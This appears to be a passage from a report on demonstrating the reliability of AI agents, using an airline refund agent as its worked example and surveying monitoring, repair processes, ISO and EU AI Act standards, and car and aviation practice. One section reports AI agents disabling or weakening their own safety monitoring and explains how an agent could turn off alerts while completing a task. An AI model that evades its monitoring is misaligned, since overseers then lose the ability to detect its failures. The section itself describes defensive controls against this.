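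The refund agent's failures may also vary more than the simple model assumes, because one misread fare rule can cause a dozen wrong payments in an afternoon. Its chart would then give false alarms more often than once every 10 months. Before relying on the chart, the airline should compare the variation in its daily failure counts with their average. It should also record how many separate causes the failures have, since 12 wrong payments from one misread rule need only one repair.

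### From a failure to a repair

A failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) is an organised process for handling failures. For example, a reviewer might find that the agent paid a passenger twice.

1. Report. The reviewer records the request, the version, the conditions, the severity and the money lost. The system owner adds the number of requests that the version had handled by then.
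2. Analyse. The building team traces the payment through the logs, tries to reproduce the failure, and searches for other passengers it affected.
3. Correct. The team repairs the cause. If the payment service accepted a second payment because the agent had generated a new request number, the repair belongs in the payment service. An extra sentence in the prompt asking the agent to be careful would be a weaker repair.
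4. Check. The validation team tests the repaired version, and the airline compares its failure rate in service with the old one.
5. Close. The system owner closes the report only when there is evidence that the repair worked. A deployed repair is not enough.

People tend to rush the fourth step. If double payments occurred about once every 20 days, an unrepaired agent would have a 37% chance of making none in the next 20 days. The airline would need about 60 days without a double payment for that chance to fall to 5%. Reproducing the failure is worth the effort because a test that recreates the original fault thousands of times can show much sooner whether the repair worked.

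Pan and colleagues treat retraining, a revised policy or a tighter permission as a repair, much as an engineer would treat a replaced part. Comparing the system before and after a repair is necessary because the repair can do harm. An agent told to be stricter about identity may start refusing genuine passengers, which would show up in the airline's second target.

Each failure should also lead to a new test. The validation team adds a test for the double payment to a set of tests for known failures, which every later version has to pass. The team should keep this set separate from the random sample used to check the target of 1 in 1,000, because past failures don't resemble normal traffic.

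OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar process for a model designed to work for long periods. It reports that limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that tests before release had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations.

### When to test again

A revalidation trigger is a change or signal, agreed in advance, that requires the system to be tested again. Agreeing on the triggers before release prevents an argument on the day, when the person who wants a change will naturally describe it as small. The airline's claim lapses with any change to the model, prompt, tools or fare rules, so a new version has to pass the tests in all four conditions before the claim covers it. Each kind of change also calls for some extra attention:

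| Trigger | Example | Extra check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier replaces the model or its safety filters | Whether the agent takes actions in a new order, such as paying before checking identity |
| Prompt | Somebody adds a line asking for shorter replies | Whether the agent now omits steps as well as words |
| Tool | Booking service renames a field | Whether the agent stops when it can't find the fare |
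| Data | Airline publishes new fare rules | Whether the agent still retrieves the old rules |
| Signal from monitoring | Failure chart reaches 4 | Whether the tests included the conditions that caused the failures |

A one-line change to a prompt can affect how well an AI system works. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, to make the model less wordy. A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's own. Anthropic reported that the new instruction, which affected three models, made the tool's coding worse in combination with other prompt changes, and that it removed the instruction four days later. Two earlier changes had also harmed the tool. Each of the three changes affected a different share of the traffic on a different schedule, and Anthropic at first found the complaints hard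 to distinguish from ordinary variation.

Anthropic's tests missed the problem. InfoQ (2026) reports that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality, and that staff were using different builds from the public. The company said it would run broader tests on each model every time it changed the system prompt, and release changes gradually after a waiting period.

Small drops in reliability take many test tasks to detect. Suppose a tool succeeds at 90% of tasks and a new prompt reduces this to 87%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a significance test at the 5% level, the company needs about 1,800 tasks for each version, so a suite of 200 tasks would usually miss it.

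Triggers based on version names miss changes that leave the name the same. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes Anthropic's explanation of one such case in August 2025. An update to the software that runs the models degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours, while the model's name stayed the same. An airline with a contract for a fixed version would have received no notice, and could have discovered the fault only through its failure chart or its daily set of fixed test requests. The refund agent could handle about 4,700 requests in that time.

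Running the full tests after every change could make the airline reluctant to fix anything. But repeat tests take less staff time than the first round, because most of that time goes into working out correct answers, which the team can reuse until the fare rules change. The team can also group small changes into one monthly release. For an urgent repair, staff can approve payments while the tests run. Some changes could follow a plan that the airline and an assessor have agreed on beforehand, as medical regulators already allow for certain devices.

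### Readiness checks for agents that staff build

Most teams lack the time or training for all this, particularly the lawyers and accountants who now build agents for their own departments. In July 2026, Levy and Berger proposed a lighter set of checks for such agents. They test whether an agent still has what it needs to work, but not whether its answers are correct.

They list nine kinds of failure, each with a matching check. The first six concern what the agent depends on and produces:

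- The model is available in a supported configuration.
- The tools respond with the expected fields.
- The agent can reach its sources, and trial searches return the right material.
- Its permissions and credentials remain active.
- Its output has the required format and contents.
- Its scheduled tasks run, and notifications arrive.

The seventh check runs sample requests and compares the answers with what the task requires. The last two checks are organisational and cover whether the agent has a valid owner and whether the company's inventory records the agent's importance, history and retirement rules.

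For each agent, the company turns these into a "readiness contract", the minimum conditions under which it considers the agent ready for use. Software runs the checks on a schedule and after relevant changes. If a minor agent fails a check, the software may only send a message to its owner, while a failure by an important agent goes to an administrator, who may restrict the agent's use.

For the refund agent, a useful condition would be that a search for the current fare rules returns the document with today's version number. If it returned last year's rules, the agent would keep answering fluently but pay the wrong amounts. Levy and Berger consider such silent failures the most challenging because they produce no error message.

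Passing the checks is weak evidence of reliability, since an agent with an owner, working tools and current rules can still misread a fare. Levy and Berger's prototype auditor is also built on a language model, so an update to that model could make the auditor less reliable too. A company could run most of the nine checks with ordinary software and use the AI auditor only for the sample answers.

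### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

Monitoring data are useful only if the agent can't change them. Otherwise, the airline can't tell whether a week without alarms means that the agent made no serious mistakes or that it stopped the alarms from reaching anyone. An agent could stop them without intending to deceive. If its task is to clear error messages and it has permission to edit the alert settings, it could finish the job by turning off the alerts. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during routine work.

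Pan and colleagues therefore want every tool call, request for credentials and outside message to pass through a separate checkpoint that the agent can't disable or alter. At the airline, this means the agent has no password for the log store, the alert settings or the failure chart. The payment service writes its own record of each refund, so the monitor doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did. People should approve any change to the monitor, including any that an AI coding assistant proposes.

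The airline also needs to check that the monitor works. It can send a fake failure through the monitor every day and confirm that the operator receives the alert. It can also compare the number of refunds in the bank's records with the number the monitor examined. If the bank paid 1,400 refunds and the monitor examined 1,350, the airline should look for the missing 50 before trusting the chart.

A supplier's monitoring can add a layer of checks outside the airline's systems, but the airline shouldn't rely on it alone. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* page, for developers who build on its models, explains that its checks run in parallel with the agent, so an action may be complete before the system identifies a problem, and stopping the agent does not undo it. OpenAI also warns that the monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and that it does not cover one of the main ways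 of connecting to its models. It advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. If the airline held each refund for a day, it could still stop the payment after an alert that arrived an hour late.

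## International and European standards on AI reliability

The airline has designed its own claim, tests, reliability case and failure chart, but an insurer or a business customer might also ask which recognised standards the work follows. The main international committee on AI standards is run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was developing another 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government.

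None of the published standards and frameworks discussed here sets a numerical reliability threshold, so the airline could follow them all and still have to choose its own limit of 1 serious failure in 1,000 requests. Some help show that an organisation manages its AI properly, while others help it describe or test how a particular system behaves.

### Standards for organisations

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes. Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI can adopt it. Three of its clauses overlap with work the airline is already doing:

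- Clause 8, on operation, requires the organisation to plan and control its AI processes. It has to repeat its risk assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes, and to assess how its systems may affect people.
- Clause 9, on performance evaluation, requires it to decide what to measure, how and when. It also has to run internal audits and have senior managers review the results.
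- Clause 10, on improvement, requires it to correct failures to meet a requirement, look for their causes and check whether the corrections worked.

The release gate, the failure chart and the process for handling failures would all be useful evidence under these clauses, but the organisation supplies the content. It also writes the criteria for the controls listed in an annex, which include verifying and validating AI systems.

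Suppose a second airline accepts 1 serious failure in 50 refund requests. At 2,000 requests a day, that limit allows its agent 40 serious failures daily, compared with two under the first airline's limit. Both airlines could hold the same certificate if they follow their own procedures. The bodies that issue the certificate have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006. To tell the two airlines apart, a customer has to ask for their targets and test results.

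ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. A team records the system's intended uses, its foreseeable misuse, the people it affects and the likely benefits and harms. Such an assessment could improve the airline's severity classes, because a wrong refusal costs the airline nothing at first but may leave a stranded passenger unable to pay for another flight. The team can identify that harm without estimating how often it will happen.

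NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and deals with reliability more directly. It divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, and "map" covers the system's context and risks. Under "measure", an organisation should demonstrate that its system is valid and reliable, and document the limits on applying its results beyond the conditions in which it developed the system. "Manage" covers how it responds to the risks it has found. An organisation that did all this well would have something close to a reliability claim with an operational envelope. However, the organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate, and NIST does not certify anyone against the framework.

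NIST is also trying to get new standards written sooner. In its Zero Drafts project, begun in 2025, NIST writes an early text with help from public comments and then passes it to a standards body, whose members develop it in the usual way. NIST's outline for a standard on AI testing comes from this project. The TEVV-Athlon framework is a separate draft. A zero draft is only a proposal, so the airline can borrow ideas from one but can't claim to comply with it.

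### Standards for systems

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series on the robustness of neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI. The first part is a 39-page technical report which, according to iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, a catalogue of standards, provides background on existing methods. The second part covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. A typical proof concerns small changes to one input. If f(x) is the network's output for input x, the network is robust at x within a distance ε when:

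f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Suppose a network reads the amounts on scanned receipts. An engineer might prove that changing the brightness of any pixels by up to 2% could not make it read a particular "7" as a "1". This is stronger than any test because the proof covers every such change, including those nobody thought to try. But it applies only to that receipt, and it doesn't show whether the network can read a torn one.

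The method doesn't transfer well to reworded refund requests. "Refund pls, flight got cancelled" shares few words with a formal letter making the same request but should lead to the same decision. Adding "not" before "cancelled" changes one word and may reverse the decision. A small distance between two texts is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent should treat them alike. Large language models are also too big for most proofs of this kind, so the airline has to rely on sampling, with testers rewording many requests and counting the failures.

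ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, meaning an organised list of the properties that make an AI system good. ISO and IEC published the first edition in 2023, and Portail Qualité listed the standard as under development in July 2026, so a revised edition is probably coming. The 2023 edition extends a general model of software quality and places robustness under reliability, alongside properties such as availability and recovery from faults. This is closer to the broad usage of Rabanser and colleagues than to the narrow one on the Bureau of Indian Standards' website. An airline could use the model to check whether its claim omits anything. For example, the claim covers what the agent does when the payment service fails, but it doesn't limit how often the agent itself may be unavailable.

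The ISO/IEC 42119 series, on testing AI, is closest to the validation team's work. Its topics include red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and the general approach to testing AI systems. The Luxembourg data sheet lists the series as under development. Once available, the relevant parts should help the team explain its methods in terms an outside assessor recognises. A testing standard can make two organisations' results easier to compare, but it doesn't determine what result is good enough.

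It makes sense that these standards don't set an acceptable failure rate, because they apply to every sector, and a rate that is tolerable for refunds could be disastrous for railway signals. Regulators and industries that know the consequences of a failure are better placed to set the rate, as aviation did with its target for catastrophic failures.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act imposes its most detailed reliability duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers systems used in eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The second covers AI in products, such as lifts, that already need safety checks under other EU laws.

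The Act originally gave providers of these systems two or three years to prepare, as the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, explained in 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since extended that period. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

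| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Amended date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the eight areas of Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by other EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

An agent that decides airline refunds probably belongs to neither group. Ordinary chatbots must still tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), this duty took effect on 2 August 2026 and the Omnibus did not defer it. Complying gives the airline little evidence of reliability, because an unreliable agent can also disclose that it is an AI.

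For a provider whose system is high-risk, these are the provisions that bear most directly on reliability:

- Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. The provider has to state the accuracy levels and the metrics in the instructions for use.
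- Article 17 requires a documented quality management system. It has to include procedures for testing before, during and after development, and set out who is accountable for what.
- Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation, which the provider must prepare before release and keep up to date. It includes the system's version, the metrics, the known limitations, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.
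- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically, so that people can trace risky situations and monitor how the system works.
- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release, under a written plan.
- Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days after a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

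An organisation with no legal duty under these articles can still use them as a checklist. The airline already has most of the documents. The articles are less useful for deciding whether its agent is good enough, because Article 15 doesn't define "appropriate". A provider could declare that its refund agent is 99% accurate, which at 2,000 requests a day means 20 wrong decisions. Readers couldn't tell from that figure whether the errors were needless handovers to staff or payments to strangers.

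The Act's term "serious incident" also differs in meaning from the airline's "serious failure". A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Paying $200 to the wrong passenger is a serious failure under the airline's claim but would not normally be a serious incident under the Act. Showing a stranger somebody else's booking might be one, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. A company that counted only the incidents it had to report would miss nearly all the failures that the airline's target covers.

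Changes to a system raise a similar problem. Under the Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the legal requirements) and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. An extra line in the prompt asking for shorter replies might not qualify, but the airline's claim still lapses.

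### How a harmonised standard works

The Act states these requirements in general terms, and European standards are supposed to provide the technical detail. The EU has divided product law in this way since 1985. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission describes how a standard acquires its legal effect:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of Europe's official standards bodies. For high-risk AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, first in 2023 and again, with amendments, in 2025.
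2. A technical committee writes the standard. CEN and CENELEC set up theirs, called JTC 21, in June 2021. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they don't write the text.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry, which is a period for outside comments. The national standards bodies that belong to CEN and CENELEC then vote on it.
4. The Commission assesses whether the finished standard satisfies the law and the original request.
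5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

A standard creates a presumption of conformity only once its reference is published in the Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers and, according to the European Commission's Q&A page, public authorities bear the burden of disproving this. National governments and the European Parliament can object to the standard afterwards, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference.

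Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. A provider may use other standards or its own technical solution, but then it has to show that its approach satisfies the law. Following the harmonised standard may be much cheaper for a small company.

An annex to each standard maps its clauses to the legal requirements they cover, and the presumption of conformity applies only to those requirements. A provider that follows a standard on quality management is presumed to have an adequate quality management system, but it still has to show that its product is accurate and robust.

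### The state of the European standards

EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems for AI providers, appears to be the only standard written for the Act's high-risk requirements to have reached the Official Journal so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July and called it the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, under Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, adds that the Commission announced the reference on 19 October.

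The October 2025 draft, part of which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has clauses on management responsibility, verification and validation, suppliers, changes to AI systems, monitoring after release and serious incidents. The final text may differ in places. The draft defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements and notes that this differs from ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, which includes customer expectations. An agent could therefore meet the draft's definition of quality even if most of the passengers who use it are dissatisfied.

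The draft also requires the provider to set its own measurable quality objectives. One of these objectives could put a number such as 1 in 1,000 into the quality management system, although the standard contains no figure. An assessor could then check whether the provider had met that objective.

The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 of the Act. It found that the standard's management system and the one the Act requires differ fundamentally in purpose and in how they define risk. ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the draft of EN 18286 defines it as the probability and severity of harm, including harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. An agent that wrongly refuses refunds might help an airline meet its financial objectives while harming its passengers. Companies that already hold an ISO/IEC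 42001 certificate may still save some work, because the draft includes an annex matching its clauses with those of the international standard.

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228 ("pr" marks a draft European standard), is less advanced. In late 2025 CEN and CENELEC expected its public enquiry to begin soon, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. It was still under development in July 2026. The draft of EN 18286 takes several definitions from prEN 18228, including one for the severity of harm, with a note that severity need not be a number. The risk management standard should eventually help the airline organise its analysis of possible failures, but it seems unlikely to specify how many failures are acceptable.

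The standard on accuracy and robustness matters most to a reliability claim, but sources give conflicting accounts of which part it is. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, gives "Accuracy and robustness" as the title of prEN 18229-2 and shows a draft dated January 2027, but the abstract on the same page describes a document about transparency. The Luxembourg data sheet also gives transparency as the subject of Part 2. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from a European initiative that supports standards experts, lists accuracy separately as Part 4.

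The most likely explanation is that the committee has split the original standard and DIN has kept an old title. If so, the draft dated January 2027 is about transparency and does not contain tests of robustness. StandICT.eu gives no development stage for the part on accuracy. Neither its entry nor the Luxembourg data sheet mentions a part on robustness, although the Commission asked for specifications on robustness.

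| Standard | Subject | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Harmonised since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency, although DIN's title is "Accuracy and robustness" | German draft dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Under development in July 2026 |
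| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Listed without a stage |
| Part number unclear | Robustness | Requested by the Commission, position unclear |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Under development in July 2026 |

A provider can therefore obtain a presumption that it manages quality properly, but not yet that its system is accurate or robust. Article 15 will apply to Annex III systems from December 2027 whether or not the missing standards are ready.

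### Mapping the refund agent's claim

The table below matches each part of the airline's claim with the standards and legal provisions that address it. It includes the AI Act only as a useful checklist. The refund agent is not necessarily high-risk under the Act, and the airline may not have to follow these provisions.

| Part of the claim | What addresses it | What the airline still has to decide |
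|---|---|---|
| Intended function | ISO/IEC 42005; EN 18286 | Exactly which decisions and payments the agent may make |
| Failure definition and severity | ISO/IEC 42005; prEN 18228 (draft) | Whether a correct payment without an identity check counts as a failure |
| Operational envelope | NIST's framework; Annex IV | Which tickets, tools and data formats are inside |
| Ordinary requests | ISO/IEC 42119 (in development); prEN 18229-4 (draft) | How to make the sample resemble real traffic |
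| Reworded requests | ISO/IEC 24029; Article 15 | Which rewordings to test, since proofs about small changes don't cover them |
| Tool faults and changed data formats | ISO/IEC 25059; Article 15 | Which faults to inject, including payments that go through before a time-out |
| Unit of exposure | No specific rule | Whether to count requests, tool calls or passengers |
| Target rate and confidence level | No figure in any of them; Article 15 requires stated accuracy levels | 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence |
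| Number of tests | No fixed number | 2,995 different requests per condition without a serious failure |
| Responsibilities | ISO/IEC 42001; EN 18286; Article 17 | Who may refuse a release |
| Records and logs | ISO/IEC 42001; prEN 18229-1 (draft); Articles 11 and 12 | How to connect each refund to the exact version that paid it |
| Monitoring and repair | ISO/IEC 42001; EN 18286; Article 72 | How many requests to review, and when the chart raises an alarm |
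| Expiry and retesting | ISO/IEC 42001; EN 18286 | Which changes end the claim |

The standards best cover the rows on responsibilities, records and monitoring. An airline starting from nothing would save time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001 for these and adding the release gate and failure chart to it. Coverage is weakest in the rows that contain numbers. It is also thin for tool faults, which may matter as much for an agent as the model's own mistakes. ISO/IEC 25059 provides terms for a system's ability to tolerate faults and recover from them, but the airline still has to work out that a payment might go through before the time-out.

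Standards from other fields, such as ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 for the structure of the reliability case, can fill some of the gaps. Statistical methods for setting the number of tests long predate AI, and the calculation behind 2,995 requests doesn't depend on the kind of system tested. Some sectors have their own rules for evidence, and a few of these set numerical requirements.

If the airline mentions standards in public, it should say what each one supports. The claim "Our management of AI is certified to ISO/IEC 42001" is about the organisation, while "Version 8 had no serious failures in 2,995 requests in each of four conditions" is about the agent. "Our refund agent is ISO-certified as reliable" would be false, because no certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers the reliability of a particular agent.

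### The dispute over the European standards

No one disputes that the standards are late. CEN-CENELEC reported that in late 2025 the Commission pressed CEN and CENELEC to deliver the "long-overdue standards". About three years passed between the first request and the first reference in the Official Journal. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their structure and scope, the level of detail in their technical requirements, and how they fitted together.

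The standards bodies have responded with measures to speed up the work. In autumn 2025, their technical board adopted two decisions in support of JTC 21, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that work had accelerated significantly by February 2026. EN 18286 followed that summer, so the measures may have helped.

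Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help a provider understand Article 15, but would not give the provider the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard.

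Critics also object that the drafting takes place in private. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that harmonised standards have legal force, so the public should know who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents. It also claimed that a few large companies dominated the work.

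CEN and CENELEC have restrictive confidentiality rules. Under their regulations, working documents should not leave the participating bodies. Their code of conduct prohibits participants from revealing others' identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. The European Commission could see only which national standards body had appointed each expert, and it had no official statistics on how many experts came from industry.

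CEN and CENELEC answered that every draft goes to a public enquiry open to all interested parties. They said they had gone beyond their usual practice for AI by adding a dedicated website, an online group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. These measures make the process easier to follow, but readers of a draft still can't tell whose proposal led to a particular clause or why the committee rejected a stricter one.

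The Commission considers industry's involvement necessary because the work needs technical expertise. It cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But the Commission did not report how many people answered, and a count of experts doesn't measure their influence. A company that can pay someone to work on standards full time may shape a draft more than several volunteers who attend occasionally.

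Trade unions described this problem in a presentation at a January 2026 event (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). They said only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part. National bodies cast the votes, and the unions don't have an expert in each of the 34 member countries. The unions have a formal right to give an opinion, but they described it as having "limited teeth". The Commission gives the confederation an average of €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, which would be less than €11,000 per country even if it all went to AI.

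The Commission also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because they would exclude anybody who works for an AI provider, and with them much of the expertise. That is a reasonable argument against excluding these experts, but it doesn't justify keeping their affiliations secret, because they could name their employers and still take part. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm their commercial interests.

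In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency (Anjinho, 2026). The decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), found no maladministration. It accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that the standards undergo a meaningful review before approval. But it encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. The office publicised this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

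The Ombudsman did not find that the Commission had acted improperly, but was not persuaded by its claim that the process was already open enough. The finished standards may be easier to obtain than the drafts. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, and says that they become part of EU law once their references appear in the Official Journal. By that reasoning, anybody should now be able to ask the Commission for EN 18286.

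Another objection is that the first harmonised standard, EN 18286, sets requirements for an organisation's processes, which can't show that a product is dependable, as the National Research Council warned in 2007. CEN and CENELEC would presumably reply that the standard was never meant to do that alone. They describe it as part of a broader suite of standards and as not specific to any sector. The Act also separately requires a quality management system, so one of the standards had to cover it.

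The standards on accuracy and robustness will need to satisfy the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, which calls for requirements about the product's design and properties, reproducible tests, and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. A standard that only required providers to "define suitable metrics" would have difficulty meeting these criteria.

A standard could let providers in each sector set their own target failure rates. It could require them to publish the target, the unit of exposure, the confidence level, the number of different test cases and the result in each condition. A refund agent and a recruitment system would have very different targets, but a buyer could see what each provider had claimed and whether its tests were large enough to support the claim. The buyer could also distinguish an airline with a failure limit of 1 in 1,000 from one with a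 limit of 1 in 50.

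## Reliability evidence in cars, aviation, medicine and banking

Carmakers, aircraft manufacturers, medical device companies and banks had to show that their systems were reliable long before AI agents existed. In each industry, someone outside the company can demand the evidence, though not always before the system goes into use. None of these industries' rules covers an airline's AI refund agent, but the airline can decide which of their requirements are worth copying.

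### Cars

Four documents cover the safety of automated vehicles, and each concerns a different way for things to go wrong.

| Document | What can go wrong | Main evidence | Similar problem for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | An electronic part or program malfunctions | Hazard analysis, hardware failure rates and prescribed development methods | The payment service crashes halfway through a refund |
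| ISO 21448 (2022) | Everything works as designed, but the design can't cope with the situation, or somebody misuses it in a foreseeable way | Tests in many driving scenarios, including a search for unknown hazards | All the tools work, but the agent misunderstands the passenger |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | An AI component makes errors because of its data, training or design | Requirements, data records and tests for that component, and monitoring in use | The model has learned an outdated fare rule |
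| UL 4600 (first edition, 2020) | The argument for the whole autonomous product has a gap | A safety case that an independent assessor has reviewed | The tests never included a payment that went through before a time-out |

Automatic emergency braking shows the difference between the two older ISO standards. ISO 26262 covers the case where a broken wire makes the car brake on an empty road. If the car brakes because its camera and software are working properly but mistake a shadow for a pedestrian, ISO 21448 applies. AI errors are mostly of the second kind, so a company that looks only for broken parts will miss them.

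ISO 26262 grades each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often a car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. The grades run from A to D, with D the strictest. For a grade D hazard, the standard's target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. It sets no equivalent figure for software, whose faults come from the design. Instead, it prescribes methods for writing and testing the program.

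A hazard's grade depends on how easily a driver could prevent the harm, so some hazards move to a stricter grade in a driverless car, where nobody can take over. Similarly, when an airline removes the staff who approve an agent's refunds, nobody is left to stop a wrong one.

UL 4600 requires the company to choose measurements that would reveal a false claim in its safety case, and to keep taking them after release. If the case assumes that the car detects cyclists at 50 metres, for example, the company should count how often the car detects one only at a shorter distance. The standard doesn't set a crash rate or a number of test miles.

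Who reviews this evidence depends on the country. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the federal regulator can later investigate defects and order recalls. A software update that repairs a safety defect counts as a recall. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless cars. In the EU, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the company can sell it. UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU applies, requires manufacturers to check whether a software update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the approval has to cover the new version too.

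The largest body of published evidence for driverless cars comes from Waymo. According to Alvarez's 2026 report for the company, its cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 220 million miles. The company's Atlanta figures imply that human drivers have about 0.22 such crashes per million miles, or about 49 over the whole distance, so a 94% reduction would leave about three. These counts are rough because human crash rates differ between cities. With only three crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 82% and 99% due to chance alone.

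Even the bottom of that range would be a large improvement. But Waymo compiled the evidence itself, most of it came after the cars began carrying passengers, and the 220 million miles combine many versions of the software. Crashes are at least a more direct measure of harm than the disengagements that companies reported in California.

### Aviation

Certified aircraft software has to meet its requirements and do nothing else. Under DO-178C, the current version of the industry's software standard, engineers divide each requirement into smaller ones and link these to the code that implements them and to the tests that check that code. They also measure structural coverage, or how much of the code the tests ran.

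Suppose an ordinary refund program has a line of code for cancelled flights. An inspector can trace the line to the fare rule it implements and the test that runs it. If no test runs the line, test coverage falls below 100%, which reveals the gap. A line that implements no requirement is also a warning sign, because it may do something nobody wanted.

A trained neural network consists of numerical weights learned from examples, and people can't find a requirement in those weights, such as how to handle cancelled flights, as they could in a line of code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that coverage also loses its meaning. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. They add that a network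 may behave slightly differently on an aircraft's computers than on the more powerful ones used to train it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a substitute called learning assurance, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a developer has to:

- show that the data suit the conditions in which the system will operate, and record how each version of the model came from them;
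- measure the model's performance on independent data;
- put a number on how well its performance will carry over to new inputs;
- show that converting the model for the aircraft's computers did not make it worse.

Approval doesn't automatically cover later changes. If the company alters the hardware or software that runs the model, it must identify which evidence the change affects and produce that evidence again.

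EASA will at first accept machine learning only in items at the three least critical of aviation's five assurance levels, and only if developers trained the model on labelled examples before installation. Developers also can't claim a lower level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began with individual applications instead of general guidance. In one, Collins Aerospace replaced a slow algorithm with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how that evidence could meet the existing rules. Collins had chosen an easy case. The pilot makes the decision, and the function is at level D, the second-lowest, for which DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage. The trial therefore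 didn't need a substitute for structural coverage, the measure that suits neural networks worst.

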